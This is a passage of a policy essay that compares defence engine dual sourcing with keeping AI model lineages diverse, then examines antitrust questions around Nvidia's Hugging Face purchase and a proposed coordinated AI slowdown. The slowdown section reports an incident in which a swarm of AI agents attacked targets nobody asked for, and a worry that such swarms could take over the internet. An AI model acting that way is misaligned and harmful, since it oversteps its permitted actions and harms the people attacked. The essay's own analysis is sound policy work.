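Pratt's engine, the F100, produced twice as much thrust for its weight as the best earlier fighter engines. According to Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, it entered service in 1974 with two serious problems. In some conditions the airflow stalled and the pilot had to shut down and restart the engine in flight, which was especially dangerous in the F-16. The engine also wore out quickly and was expensive to maintain. Pratt had met the specification and warned the Air Force about the maintenance costs, so it wanted to be paid for fixing the problems. The Air Force was partly to blame, and it had no other supplier.

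GE had lost the contests to power these aircraft. In 1975 it built a demonstrator based on its engine for the B-1 bomber, spending at least $20 million of its own money. The Air Force gave GE a $79.7 million development contract in 1979, partly to pressure Pratt. In total, the Air Force spent about $330 million developing GE's engine, the F110, while an entirely new design would have cost about $1.5 billion.

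The prototype changed Pratt's behaviour before the Air Force had ordered any F110s for its fleet. Drewes (1987) recounts in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* that Pratt made an unsolicited offer in December 1982, with warranties and prices it had refused to give in 1977 and 1978. Pratt believed the offer would save the government about $3 billion, but the Air Force thought a real competition would bring a better one.

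The Air Force asked GE and Pratt to price about 2,000 engines, with separate prices for winning 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the order. Pratt made a good offer for the whole order but deliberately unattractive ones for a share of it. In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. It had already bought another 120 from Pratt for the same year, so the year's purchases were more evenly split. By the earlier formula, the effective number of suppliers was 1.6 for the contested order but almost 2 for the whole year.

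The contracts also included three warranties. For three years or 1,000 flight hours, the manufacturer had to fix or pay for defects in materials and workmanship. For eight years or 3,000 cycles of use, it had to repair or replace the hottest parts if the engine lost too much thrust or burned too much fuel. It also guaranteed that, from 1989 to 1995, mechanics would not have to remove engines more often than a set limit. Engineers told Camm that the warranties had not changed their designs. The main benefit was that each company had to reveal how well it expected its engine to perform.

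### What the Air Force got for its money

Both new engines were far better than the old F100. Camm's figures date from 1986, the year the new engines reached operational units, so they probably come largely from tests and projections.

| | Old F100 | GE's F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls needing a restart, per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
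| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Support cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
| Life of the hot section, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Competition explains only part of the improvement. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, compared the new engines with others of the same period that had not faced a rival, and found that the competing engines were no more reliable (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012, *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*). In the 1970s the Air Force had introduced tougher durability tests and a more cautious development process, which benefited engines in general. Pratt had also started work on most of its improvements before the formal contest.

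The evidence that competition made Pratt more responsive is stronger. Before the contest, Pratt and the Air Force had argued for years about who should pay for repairs. Afterwards the Air Force got fixed prices, warranties and better rights to the technical data it needed to buy spare parts elsewhere. Those rights mattered because Pratt made only about 20% of the F100's parts and added its own margin to the rest. It had offered one nozzle assembly for $2,469, while another company sold the same part for $1,395.

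Estimates of the savings on the engines vary. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), by Congress's auditor, GAO, cites Air Force data from the first four years showing savings of nearly 30% on purchases, about 16% on operation and support, and 21% overall. These figures compare actual costs with the Air Force's own earlier forecast, which may have been too high. Woolsey and colleagues instead estimated what prices would have been without competition, and found savings of 11–18% on purchases in two engine competitions. The lower range is probably safer to use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* notes that the Air Force's main goal was reliability rather than savings.

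Pratt and GE competed for Air Force engine purchases for about two decades. Pratt delivered its last F100 to the Air Force in the early 2000s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pratt & Whitney Gets More Than $1.2 Billion for F100 Engine Sustainment*. GE (2021) announced in October that it had become the only engine supplier for the Air Force's newest version of the F-15.

### The cost of splitting an order

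Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. Suppose the cost of an engine falls by 10% each time a company doubles its total output. If two companies each make half of the engines, each has completed one doubling fewer than a single producer would have, so its unit cost is higher by a factor of

1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

Splitting the order equally therefore raises costs by about 11%, so competition has to cut prices by 10% to cancel this out, since 1.11 × 0.9 ≈ 1. With a 70–30 split, costs rise by about 9.9% and prices have to fall by 9%. If the cost fell by 20% with each doubling, an equal split would raise costs by 25%, and competition would have to cut prices by 20%.

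The buyer also has to pay to develop the second engine or qualify its manufacturer. If this costs $1 billion, the price cut needed to break even depends heavily on the size of the order.

| Production cost with one supplier | With an equal split | Price cut needed to recover the extra $1bn too |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $5.6bn | 28% |
| $10bn | $11.1bn | 19% |
| $20bn | $22.2bn | 15% |

Only the largest of these orders would break even at the savings of 11–18% that Woolsey and colleagues found. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined four dual-sourced missile programmes and found that the government lost money on all of them. Earlier research had reported significant savings, but *A Review of the Literature* points out that some of it left out the costs of setting up the competition. A buyer should therefore have a reason other than price for wanting two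 suppliers.

### The F-35's cancelled engine

From 1996, the Pentagon planned to buy two interchangeable engine designs for the single-engine F-35. Pratt would supply the F135, and a joint company owned by GE and Rolls-Royce would supply the F136. The F135 descended from Pratt's engine for the F-22, another new fighter, while the F136 was a different design. GAO warned in 2007 that relying on Pratt alone could leave almost the entire fighter fleet dependent on similar engine cores. In this report's terms, the F-22 and F-35 engines would have been two models from one lineage.

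The Pentagon first tried to cancel the F136 in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it. The two sides then argued over several estimates of the second engine's cost.

GAO calculated in 2007 that keeping the F136 engine would add $3.6–4.5 billion in costs, and that competition would have to save 10.3–12.3% to recover this. It thought savings of that size were reasonable to expect, given the experience with the F-16. In 2010, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* raised the estimate of the extra cost to $4.5–5.7 billion, but the percentage savings needed hardly changed.

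Woolsey and colleagues estimated $8.8 billion, including $4.6 billion to support two designs over several decades with separate spare parts, software and engineers. GAO had assumed that the second design would add nothing to support costs once the aircraft were in service. Without the $4.6 billion, their estimate falls to $4.2 billion, which is within GAO's original range, although the two estimates used dollars of different years.

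| Estimate | Extra cost | Savings needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2007 | $3.6–4.5bn | 10.3–12.3% of purchase and support costs |
| Woolsey and colleagues, competition for purchases only | $8.8bn | 40% of purchase costs |
| Woolsey and colleagues, competition for purchases and support | $8.8bn | 18% of purchase and support costs |
| GAO, 2010 | $4.5–5.7bn | 10.1–12.6% over the engine's life |
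| Pentagon, 2010 | $2.9bn, up to 2016 only | Not calculated |

The higher estimate is more convincing because GAO assumed that competition would reduce the cost of support but didn't count what a second design would add to it. Savings of 40% on purchases were implausible, and the Pentagon had rarely made engine makers compete on support as well.

The F136 would still have provided insurance against a fault in the F135, at a price that can be estimated from the institute's figures. In discounted terms, the extra cost was $5.1 billion and the purchases were worth about $13 billion. If competition had saved 11–18% of the purchase cost, or $1.4–2.3 billion, the government would have paid a net $2.8–3.7 billion for the insurance. GAO put the undiscounted cost of the whole F-35 programme at more than $338 billion at the time.

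Woolsey and colleagues mention two such engine faults. One affected two thirds of the military's AV-8B jets for up to a year, and the other grounded every B-1B bomber for about two months. In 1998 and 2002, the Pentagon's own advisory groups had recommended keeping the F136, mainly for reasons such as readiness and preserving a second manufacturer. They expected only marginal savings.

The Pentagon ended the contract in April 2011. Its detailed analysis from 2007 had slightly favoured one supplier, and a partial update in 2009 had slightly favoured two. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) criticised the department for going more than four years without a full comparison of costs and benefits, although the F-35 programme had changed a great deal. The Pentagon replied that the costs were "significant and immediate", that the benefits were speculative and many years away, and that the F135 was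 performing well in tests. This is a reasonable position for a department that is short of money, but the same reasoning would rule out any second source with a long development period.

Pratt's engine later had problems with its turbine blades, whose protective coatings broke down early, especially in sandy places. Workshops could not repair the engines quickly enough. At one point more than 40 F-35s had no working engine, an Air Force official told Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Sustainment Is Improving, But Lawmakers' Patience Is Growing Thin*. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2022) reports that in January 2021 the F-35 programme office projected it could be short of about 800 engines by 2030 if it did not take considerable action, which could have grounded 43% of the fleet. The office has since shortened repair times.

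The F136 might have prevented only some of these problems. A different engine might have had more durable blades, and a second manufacturer could have added repair capacity. However, GAO found in 2023 that the F-35's overworked cooling system forces the engine to run beyond its design limits, which will add $38 billion in maintenance costs. The F136 had to fit the same aircraft and would probably have faced the same demands. Two independent designs can fail for the same reason if both have to meet the same mistaken requirement.

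### Ways to keep a second supplier going

Governments have several ways to keep a second supplier, and they differ in whether they produce a second design.

With split awards, the buyer divides each year's order between two suppliers and can change the shares later. The loser of one round stays in business and can win a bigger share of the next. Pratt's attempt to win all or nothing shows why the buyer should ask for prices for several possible shares before choosing.

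Under licensed production, a second company builds the first company's design. *Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone, 2022) reports that the US military has often used this for missiles, including Sidewinder and Tomahawk. In the 1980s the Navy also had Pratt build GE's F404 engine. The two companies competed for orders for four years, but GAO was told that this arrangement was not ideal because it involved no competition between designs.

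A licence works better with technology transfer, in which the original developer hands over drawings and teaches the newcomer how to make the product. This can reduce the 11% penalty in the earlier example. If the second company learned everything the first knew, the penalty would disappear, though each factory would still have its own overheads. GE used a similar method for spare parts, promising to find and train second manufacturers and support them until the Air Force was satisfied.

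Funded prototypes are the best way to get a different design, and they can improve a buyer's bargaining position before it orders anything, but a prototype without a buyer may never become a product. More recently, the Air Force paid both GE and Pratt to develop new engines sized for the F-35. Rodriguez (2025), in *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, sees many similarities between this programme and the 1980s competition, but also obstacles that kept it from repeating the earlier success.

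### From 51 prime contractors to five

While the Pentagon was developing two engines for the F-35, it was encouraging the rest of the defence industry to consolidate. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest contractors to a dinner that became known as the "Last Supper". Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that Aspin told him he probably wouldn't like what he was about to hear. Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, warned the guests that military spending would fall much further. Aviation Week's *Forging Industry's New Shape* reports that Perry later predicted most parts of the industry would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s peak size.

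There was a good economic case for mergers. Woolsey and colleagues assume that about 15% of an engine maker's costs are fixed. If such a company loses two thirds of its orders, its fixed cost per unit triples and its total cost per unit rises by 30%. Three such companies could avoid most of the increase by merging and closing surplus factories.

In July 1993 the Pentagon decided to let companies charge it for some of the costs of merging. Brookings' *Merger Mania* called this a secret reinterpretation of the rules that fleeced taxpayers, and reported that Lockheed Martin alone expected to receive at least $1 billion. But GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997) found that the government got back nearly $2 for every dollar it paid towards five mergers. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) reported that the Pentagon expected seven mergers to save it $3.3 billion by 2000, and estimated that it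 had already saved $2.1 billion (64%).

The mergers therefore probably saved money at first. But Congress had also asked how much they lowered the prices of weapons, and GAO could not find a workable way to determine this precisely. The calculations covered only the savings from restructuring, not what the government might pay later because it had fewer companies to choose from.

The government eventually set a limit on mergers in March 1998, when the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. The companies abandoned the deal in July. Northrop is now one of five prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon on major weapons. There were 51 in 1990, according to Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022). A count of companies can exaggerate the loss of variety, since a merged company may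 keep several designs, but the figures for individual types of weapon also fell sharply, according to the Pentagon's February 2022 review, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022).

| Suppliers of | Around 1990 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |

The review concluded that the Pentagon increasingly relied on a few companies for critical capabilities. The White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022) blamed "extreme consolidation" for weaker competition and greater security risks. The government had spent public money on mergers in the 1990s, and three decades later it was looking for ways to undo some of their effects. This is hard because creating a second supplier after one has gone costs much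 more than keeping one. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* gives the example of a new submarine builder, which would need a shipyard that costs billions of dollars.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Under licensed production, one fault in the design can ground every aircraft, just as one fault in an open-weight model can affect every company's version of it. As in the earlier four-model example, a second, independent design makes it much less likely that all aircraft are grounded at once but more likely that some are. An air force still gains from the second design, because it can defend the country with half its fleet.

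A buyer who looks only at cost will tend to choose a second producer of the same design over a second design. Woolsey and colleagues point out that the first option is easier to justify economically, because the customer needs only one set of spare parts and support staff. Their estimate of 11–18% savings also includes the F404, which had two manufacturers but one design, so lower prices don't show that a buyer has gained protection against a shared fault.

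Splitting engine orders is expensive because each manufacturer builds fewer engines and so learns less about building them cheaply. This matters little for AI, because a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing. The main extra cost of a second model is another round of training. Engines also serve for decades, which gives competition time to repay the investment, whereas a new AI model may be out of date within a year. A government that wants a second AI lineage therefore has to keep supporting new generations of it. It also has to make decisions much faster than it could with engines, where seven years passed between GE's first development contract and the first operational squadron with its engines.

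Weapons makers also depend on governments more than AI developers do. Few customers want a fighter engine, so a company that loses the main contract may leave the field. Leading AI developers sell to businesses and consumers worldwide, who can pay for several base models without military funding. A government may only have to pay for security approval and for adapting its software, as with the Pentagon's current AI suppliers. The F110 also benefited from outside demand, because GE could use related parts in the B-1 bomber and in an engine it also sold to airlines, which lowered production costs by about 25%.

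But private demand also weakens the government's influence. The Air Force could threaten to take away most of Pratt's fighter engine business, and Pratt had to respond. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of other users can more easily refuse a government's terms. Commercial customers may also all prefer the same model, in which case military orders alone are unlikely to keep a second lineage at the frontier.

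## Antitrust: a merger review and a request for an exemption

Competition law applies to AI developers whether or not they do business with the government. Authorities can block a merger or attach conditions to it. They can also stop a dominant company from using tactics that shut out rivals, such as making customers buy two products together. In serious cases, a court can order a company to sell part of its business or give competitors access to something they need. The law also prohibits agreements between rivals that restrict competition, such as price fixing.

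Two disputes from September 2026 help show how far antitrust powers can keep AI diverse. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and the heads of the leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down together.

### Competition is not the same as variety

If twenty companies each have 5% of a market and all sell adapted versions of one Qwen model, the market's effective number of lineages is 1. But its Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which authorities use to measure concentration, is 20 × 5² = 500. That is far below 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

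A merger between companies with shares of a and b per cent raises the index by 2ab. If two of the twenty companies merge, the index rises by 50 and the number of lineages stays the same. If a company with 20% buys one with 10%, the index rises by 400, even if the buyer keeps training both families of models. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hardly changes the index in any market, because the two companies mostly sell different things.

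Protecting competition also protects variety when a merger would end an independent line of models, or when a dominant company can cut a newcomer off from chips, customers or distribution. However, competition also gives developers a strong reason to copy whatever works, which is good for customers but makes the models more alike.

### Nvidia and the platform

Nvidia announced on 3 September that it would buy Hugging Face. Of the $12.93 billion price, about $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to staff who stay, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. Hugging Face's platform hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and more than 18 million developers use it.

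Hugging Face stores a small developer's models and delivers the very large files to users. Its search pages help users find models they have never heard of, and its free software lets them run a model with a few lines of code. The software matters especially for a model with an unusual design, because few people will try a model that the standard tools can't load.

Nvidia also publishes its own models and is in talks to take over or invest more in Reflection AI, another maker of open models, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. If it owned Hugging Face, Nvidia could rank its own models higher, use private data to see which start-ups are growing, or delay support for other companies' chips.

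The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. These questions accompany a wider investigation that began under President Biden. 华尔街见闻 reports that officials also want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment. By late October there was no public sign of a second request, the formal demand for documents that starts an in-depth review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

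Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open source and to let it work with many cloud, chip and AI suppliers. The promise is partly plausible because Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it gains when more people run more models, whoever made them. A closed-model company such as OpenAI would have much more reason to let the platform decline. But Nvidia has less reason to help models run well on AMD's or Google's chips, and a platform can remain open to everyone while its owner quietly favours some users. The Justice Department could make the promise enforceable by requiring published ranking rules, equal treatment of rival chips and a barrier between Nvidia's staff and customers' private data, with an outside monitor to check all three.

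Favouritism would harm competition but might not reduce variety. Suppose five open lineages have 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10% of downloads, which gives an effective number of 3.8. Nvidia owns one of the two smallest. The effective number rises to 4.5 if Nvidia uses the platform to take 10 percentage points from the leader, but falls to 3.6 if it takes all 10 from the other small lineage. The first case is plausible because Qwen is far ahead of Nvidia in downloads.

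A condition requiring Nvidia to keep Hugging Face's download counts and the labels identifying each model's parent public would also be worthwhile. Most of what outsiders know about the spread of Qwen comes from these records, and keeping them public would cost Nvidia almost nothing.

### Europe's turnover thresholds

The European Commission may have no automatic right to review the purchase. Its main test requires the companies to have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them to have more than €250 million each in the EU. An alternative test lowers the second figure to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in at least three member states. Nvidia is easily large enough, so the Commission's right to review depends on Hugging Face's European sales. Those could be too low even though the company is worth $13 billion, because it gives away most of what it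 makes.

Member states can refer smaller deals to the Commission, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that a state can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. Italy can call in deals below its normal thresholds, and in the same year it used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, but Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the Commission should never have reviewed it.

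The case is still pending. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could lose one of its ways to review the Hugging Face purchase. Other ways to review it would remain. Germany, for example, reviews deals worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there. National authorities can also challenge a completed purchase as an abuse of dominance, although undoing a merger is much harder than stopping one.

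A merger review threshold based on purchase price suits AI better than one based on sales, because a start-up with an original base model may have no revenue when a larger company buys it.

### Stakes and hiring deals

Large companies have also gained influence over AI developers without buying them. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The investors had acquired shares of revenue or profits, and rights to be consulted or to exclude others. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive to change cloud provider, give investors sensitive information about a competitor, and leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that anyone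 had broken the law.

European authorities looked at whether such arrangements counted as mergers. The UK's authority is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

| Deal | Authority | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, 2025 | No merger to review, because Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | No lasting control |
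| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, 2024 | Below the UK thresholds |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, 2024 | A merger, but no serious harm to competition |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, 2024 | A merger in substance, but no review after member states withdrew their requests |

The investments probably increased the number of lineages. Anthropic needed a lot of money to train its own base models, and without Amazon and Google it might have had to sell itself or build on another company's models. The Justice Department faced this problem when it sought remedies for Google's search monopoly. It first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences. It would be better to regulate the terms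 of the investments. A regulator could ban exclusive cloud contracts and stop investors from seeing technical secrets while leaving the investment in place.

Hiring deals are more likely to end a lineage of models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own large models, and paid to license its technology. Inflection then turned to services for businesses. The CMA's decision to clear the deal was reasonable on competition grounds, since few people used Inflection's chatbot, but a small company can still be one of very few that train large base models. A few months later Google hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology, and Character.AI announced that it would rely more on other developers' models. Both deals reduced the number of teams training their own large models without reducing the number of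 companies.

The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia arranged its $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid a merger review, according to Stan. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives. Authorities could close this gap in merger review by requiring companies to report any deal that combines a licence with the hiring of most of a technical team. They would then have to decide which deals to block, and blocking a deal can't force engineers to stay at a start-up that has run out of money.

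### The proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the rate at which AI models become more capable. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors. The second is that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

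Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that the plan would not stop training, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research.

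Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. Amodei therefore wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

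It is unclear how narrow the exemption would be. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than permission to talk about safety.

Earlier in 2026, some senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The idea met strong opposition once the slowdown became a public issue. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration used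 the phrase "moat-digging" to express the same suspicion, that the leading companies want to keep competitors out.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. At the end of September, he and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### The consumer lawsuit

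On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the public exchange on 12 September and a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

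The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption. They object only to an agreement between the companies.

The subscribers' first difficulty will be proving that there was an agreement. Four executives who praise a proposal in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and Altman's reply welcomed federal safety requirements and did not set a speed. A court will probably want evidence of a commitment, or at least of behaviour that makes little sense without one. The July statement helps explain why companies might want an agreement, but it called on governments to act. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed them or soon would, at a time when models were improving very quickly.

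### How a court would judge a slowdown

US courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show first that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

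A 1978 Supreme Court decision makes a safety argument hard to use under this test. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price for projects, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defends an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous is making nearly the same argument.

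The decision does not rule out all cooperation on safety. A shared test can help customers compare models, and a warning about a newly discovered attack lets each company improve its own product. Both can make competition work better. The legal risk therefore depends mostly on the subject of the agreement.

| Subject of the agreement | Likely legal risk in the US | Likely effect on variety |
|---|---|---|
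| Reports of incidents and security flaws | Low | Small |
| Common safety tests | Low to moderate | Models may share the tests' blind spots |
| A common training method for safety | Moderate | Models become more alike |
| A limit on the speed of training or release | High | Ranking of developers may freeze |

Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, and it answers in a business review letter. In 2000 it issued one for a programme in which energy companies would share information about cybersecurity. But such a letter doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, who can win three times their damages, so even a company with harmless plans has good reason to prefer an exemption from Congress.

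Other protections already exist. Companies that register a joint research project face only single damages, but the law that sets this limit does not generally protect agreements to restrict members' other research. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement whose members get a defence against antitrust claims. It did this for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that the debate about a waiver understates how much such arrangements allow companies to do.

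EU law has a more explicit exception. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that improve production or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable and must not eliminate competition. A common test could probably meet these conditions. An agreement to delay technical progress would have trouble meeting the requirement to improve production or promote progress, unless its members could show that safer models were themselves an improvement.

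The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the opinions of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the leading developers had already shown they would not avoid the risks voluntarily. Another thought existing law was enough but wanted faster business review letters, and warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that kept rivals out. A third thought it dangerous for agencies to weigh safety against competition, since they would then have to weigh every other political aim too. Only one was open to an exemption. The group was small and chosen by a business lobby, but its members reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

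### Could coordination entrench the leaders?

The leading developers have an interest in a slowdown that keeps them in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to persuade companies to join, but an antitrust lawyer might describe the purpose of a cartel in the same terms.

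Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading developers depends on who has to join. Suppose the leaders work at half speed for a year, while a developer four months behind them carries on as before. The leaders make six months' worth of progress and the outsider makes twelve, so the outsider ends up two months ahead. An agreement among the leaders alone would therefore help their competitors, so the leaders would want it to cover every developer. The outsider would then still be behind at the end of the year, and the leaders would have kept their customers for longer.

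A universal limit could treat newcomers better by applying only above the level of capability at which the danger begins. Newcomers could then catch up at full speed until they reached that level. Companies already past it would prefer a limit on everyone's rate of improvement.

The other kind of coordination, on methods, can reduce the pressure on each company to find something better, even when it looks like safety research. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The carmakers had shared patents and, according to the complaint, agreed to delay installing new devices. They settled without admitting guilt.

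Sharing methods may still be worth it. In the earlier example, four developers each had a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and the shared-cause fraction was one fifth. Suppose a common safety method halves each developer's risk but raises the shared-cause fraction to one half, because any gap in the method affects them all.

| | All four models fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate methods | 2.0% | 30% |
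| Common method | 2.5% | 12% |

The common method is much better if one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster, and slightly worse if the world needs one safe model to fall back on. It would improve both figures only if it reduced each developer's risk below 4%. These inputs are invented, but the comparison suggests that authorities should not reject common safety methods just because they make models more alike. Developers could keep their models more varied by agreeing on the result a model must achieve and letting each company choose its own method.

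Developers may copy each other without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Antitrust law does not prohibit this, so strict enforcement would do little to keep safety methods different.

### Could enforcement prevent a useful slowdown?

If each developer would slow down only if the others did, a ban on agreements between them could keep them all racing. A company that delays a model on its own may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, while the danger from those rivals remains. The July statement suggests that senior employees at several companies feel this pressure.

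A company can still pause without a waiver if it acts alone. The second essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But this is weak evidence that companies can pause for long enough to matter, because Anthropic was among the leaders and six weeks is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had in mind.

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem. US companies may lobby together for a law, and a limit that Congress imposes on all of them is not a private agreement. Amodei's second essay proposes a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on both self-improvement by AI and the overall pace of AI development. But Congress may act too late or not at all, and the president has already rejected calls for regulation.

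Hanley and Rao (2026) go further than most critics in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. The government could quickly approve talks about incidents, attacks and test results, with officials present and minutes published. The companies would not be allowed to discuss prices, customers or release dates. Such talks carry little risk to competition, and fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to withhold a warning about a dangerous flaw.

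An agreement on speed needs more control, because rivals who agree on when to release products are very close to agreeing on how hard to compete. If Congress won't set a limit itself, it could authorise a temporary agreement that an agency supervises. The agreement should expire unless the agency renews it, cover only models above a dangerous level of capability, and give newcomers and independent safety experts a say. This would take longer to arrange than the waiver the companies want, and the delay could do harm in an emergency, so it would make sense to pass the law before anyone needs it.

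### Remedies that preserve base training

Authorities that want more model lineages have to choose remedies differently from those that only want lower prices. Forcing a dominant developer to sell access to its model would add sellers and probably improve terms for customers, but all the sellers would depend on the same weights.

| Remedy | What it preserves or adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
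| Blocking a purchase that would end a model family | An existing lineage | The developer may fail anyway |
| Selling a complete model business to a new owner | An existing lineage | Staff may leave, and the weights have to move |
| Equal access to chips and cloud computing | A chance to train new base models | Newcomers still need money |
| A neutral hosting platform | Users for new models | Needs constant monitoring |
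| Compulsory access to a model as a service | Resellers | No new lineage |
| Compulsory licensing of weights | Adapted versions of one lineage | More copies to steal |

The sale of a model business works only if it includes the training data, code, researchers and a supply of computing power. A buyer who gets only the finished model can sell it for a few months but can't train the next one. In a hiring deal, by contrast, the buyer takes the people and leaves the old weights behind.

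Equal access to chips is probably the most useful of these remedies for newcomers. If the Justice Department finds that Nvidia gives more chips to customers who buy its other products, it could ask a court to order Nvidia to stop. The order would help developers whatever design they chose, and no official would have to judge which model deserves support. It would also help any developer who builds a dangerous model, so it would not replace safety rules.

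Compulsory licensing of weights is the riskiest option. A secure licence would give a few companies copies of a frontier model, and each copy would be another target for thieves. Publishing the weights would give many more people access to an existing model lineage, but nobody could undo the release.

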